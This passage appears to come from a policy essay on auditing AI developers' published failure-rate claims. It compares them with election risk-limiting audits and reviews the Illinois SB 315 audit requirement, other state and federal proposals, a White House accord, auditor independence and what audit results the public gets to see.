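A usage log for a past period is the exception, because it is finite. If the auditor never draws the same record twice, the audit eventually becomes a full count, as an election audit does. It can end sooner if the auditor finds enough failures to disprove the claim. In a log of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 failures disprove a claim that fewer than 1% failed. If the true rate were 2%, finding that many would mean checking about 50,000 conversations, which would take one person five months at a minute each.

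Whether auditors can grade a whole log depends mainly on its size. One person could regrade a 10,000-answer test in about a month. At the same speed, 100 people could grade a million conversations in about a month, but grading one week of ChatGPT's answers would take more than 80,000 people a year, assuming ten requests per user. Grading everything is more realistic for a specialist product, one business customer's records, or a fixed test whose answers the developer has stored.

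A full count needs the same complete, committed log as a sample, and it loses the privacy advantage of reading only a few hundred conversations. A model could grade the whole log cheaply, but its false alarms would distort the count.

A full count can correct a claim about a past period, such as "fewer than 1% of conversations in March contained a failure", but not a claim about a future period. Developers who want an audit that is certain to end in a definite answer should therefore make claims about past periods.

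### Election audits in practice

Election audits don't always meet the standard that makes them an attractive model. Georgia had to audit a statewide contest in November 2020, and its secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, chose the presidential race. Joe Biden led by about 12,000 votes out of five million. At a 10% risk limit, a polling audit of a race that close would need roughly 800,000 ballots on average. Raffensperger's office decided to count every ballot by hand because of the margin, and the count took under a week.

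The hand count confirmed that Biden had won and found nearly 6,000 ballots in four counties that were missing from the original totals. A sample drawn from an incomplete manifest could have missed them. Officials added the missing votes to the machine count and certified that total instead of the hand count. They cited research in which hand counts were off by up to 2%, and said the differences they found were well within that range. In a full count of AI answers, graders would probably disagree much more often than people counting votes do.

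The more serious dispute is about whether the paper ballots were reliable. Most Georgians who voted in person used touchscreen machines that printed their ballots, the kind of record that Appel and Stark distrust. Stark, an expert witness for voters and activists who sued over the machines, argued that the count was not a genuine risk-limiting audit because nobody had established that the paper record was complete and showed what voters had chosen.

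State officials reply that each printout lists the voter's choices in readable text. They also point to a University of Georgia study they commissioned, in which most voters at least looked at their printouts. In 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that the machines had security flaws, but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2025 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the ruling did not settle the technical question.

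In January 2021, about two months after Michigan certified its 2020 presidential election result, state officials checked more than 18,000 ballots. They called this an audit exercise and said it showed that the machines had counted accurately, but it would have been too late to correct a wrong result. AI audits could easily have the same problem, because developers often replace a model within months.

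Colorado audits election results before certifying them, but the risk limit applies only to the contests that officials choose to set the sample size. Auditors also check other contests on the ballots they draw, which may reveal errors but doesn't guarantee a correction. If an AI developer chose which of its claims to have audited, the risk limit would likewise not cover the others.

### What the Illinois law requires

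Illinois has gone furthest toward requiring audits of AI developers. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on managing "catastrophic risk", such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company must write and follow a safety framework. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results.

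| What a sampling audit needs | What the Illinois law provides |
|---|---|
| A claim about a behavioral rate | No required rate or limit; the developer summarizes its own risk assessments |
| A random sample | No sampling rule or risk limit; the auditor follows generally accepted standards and describes the method used |
| Access to records | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, with no specific mention of usage logs |
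| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| A remedy for a false claim | Fines in some cases, but no rule for correcting the figure or delaying release |

The law requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". But a summary doesn't include the individual answers and grades that an auditor would need for a comparison audit. The auditor might be able to get those under the access rule, because they could be necessary for checking that the developer reported its results properly.

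A false failure rate could lead to a fine if it amounted to a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed its model almost never helped people make biological weapons might be liable, but a false claim about how often the model refused harmless requests would probably fall outside the law. The company would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

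The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company this part of the law covers. Fines of this size might not deter a company with as much at stake as Meta had in Japan.

A developer could make a sampling audit legally binding on itself, because the Illinois General Assembly made it a violation for a company to break its own safety framework. Suppose a company's framework promised to release a model only after a sequential test had confirmed that the model failed on less than a stated share of requests for help with weapons. The annual auditor would have to check whether the company had kept that promise, and the state could fine the company if it had not. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change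 and a justification within 30 days.

### California, New York and the federal proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, share most of the Illinois law's definitions and structure. Illinois added the audit requirement, among other features, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), contrasts this independent check with the California and New York laws, which rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

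California and New York both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and both can fine companies that don't comply. These rules may give outsiders more claims to check, but neither state sets rates for model behavior or a sampling method, or gives outside auditors a right to examine the company records they would need to check those claims.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports California's approach as a first step that produces evidence for later policy and calls for a stronger system of outside assessment. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

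The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A separate discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a part on independent verification. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

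Illinois can also let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act and the audits it requires, but only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and require independent audits.

### The White House accord

Six leading developers will probably have outside auditors before any law requires it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

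Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

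The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories later agreed to deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

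An auditor hired in December could therefore start work before the company has settled the standards for its controls. The four layers do not include a behavioral rate, a sampling method or publication of the auditor's findings. They do call for the company to fix problems, which might lead it to correct a false figure. But an auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as intended without checking any of the failure rates the company has published.

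### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an auditor might still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The law doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically or give the state a role in choosing them.

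The accord's rules are looser. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, points out that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that a firm might assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that customers would mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of auditors' work.

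Another professional auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications could keep out cheaper rivals. The gaps in the accord are still real, but this interest is a reason to ask whether each proposed qualification would improve audits or mainly restrict competition.

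Some states have started to regulate the auditors themselves. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. One starts a process for setting audit standards, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the wording of an Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

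A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient firm on it. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on developers. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, so it has a way to collect such a levy. Random assignment would also make it harder for a developer to commission several audits and use only the best one.

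### What the public gets to see

Observers of an election audit can check its arithmetic, but under the Illinois law the public gets only a summary and a redacted report. The company may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. If the state obtains the full report or the auditor's working papers, they are exempt from public records requests.

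Publishing even a redacted report makes it harder for a company to hide a bad annual audit result. But the company could first commission private audits and fix only the problems it expected the official auditor to find. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the board, so outsiders might not learn that the company had failed an audit.

A developer could publish much of what readers need without revealing trade secrets or private conversations. It could disclose the exact claim, the population, the number of records drawn, the failures and missing records, the grading rule, the stopping rule, and every earlier attempt to audit the same claim. With those details, anyone could recalculate the running number and check whether it had reached the threshold. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's grades unless a second auditor checked some of them.

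Secrecy is also an issue in the government's reviews of AI models. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged Trump to publish the framework for a separate voluntary program that reviews advanced models. If officials keep the criteria secret, a favorable review gives the public little basis for judging any particular claim.

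In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company might cite a favorable audit of its safety procedures when critics question a failure rate that the auditor never tested. The auditor could prevent some of this confusion by listing the published claims that the audit did not cover.
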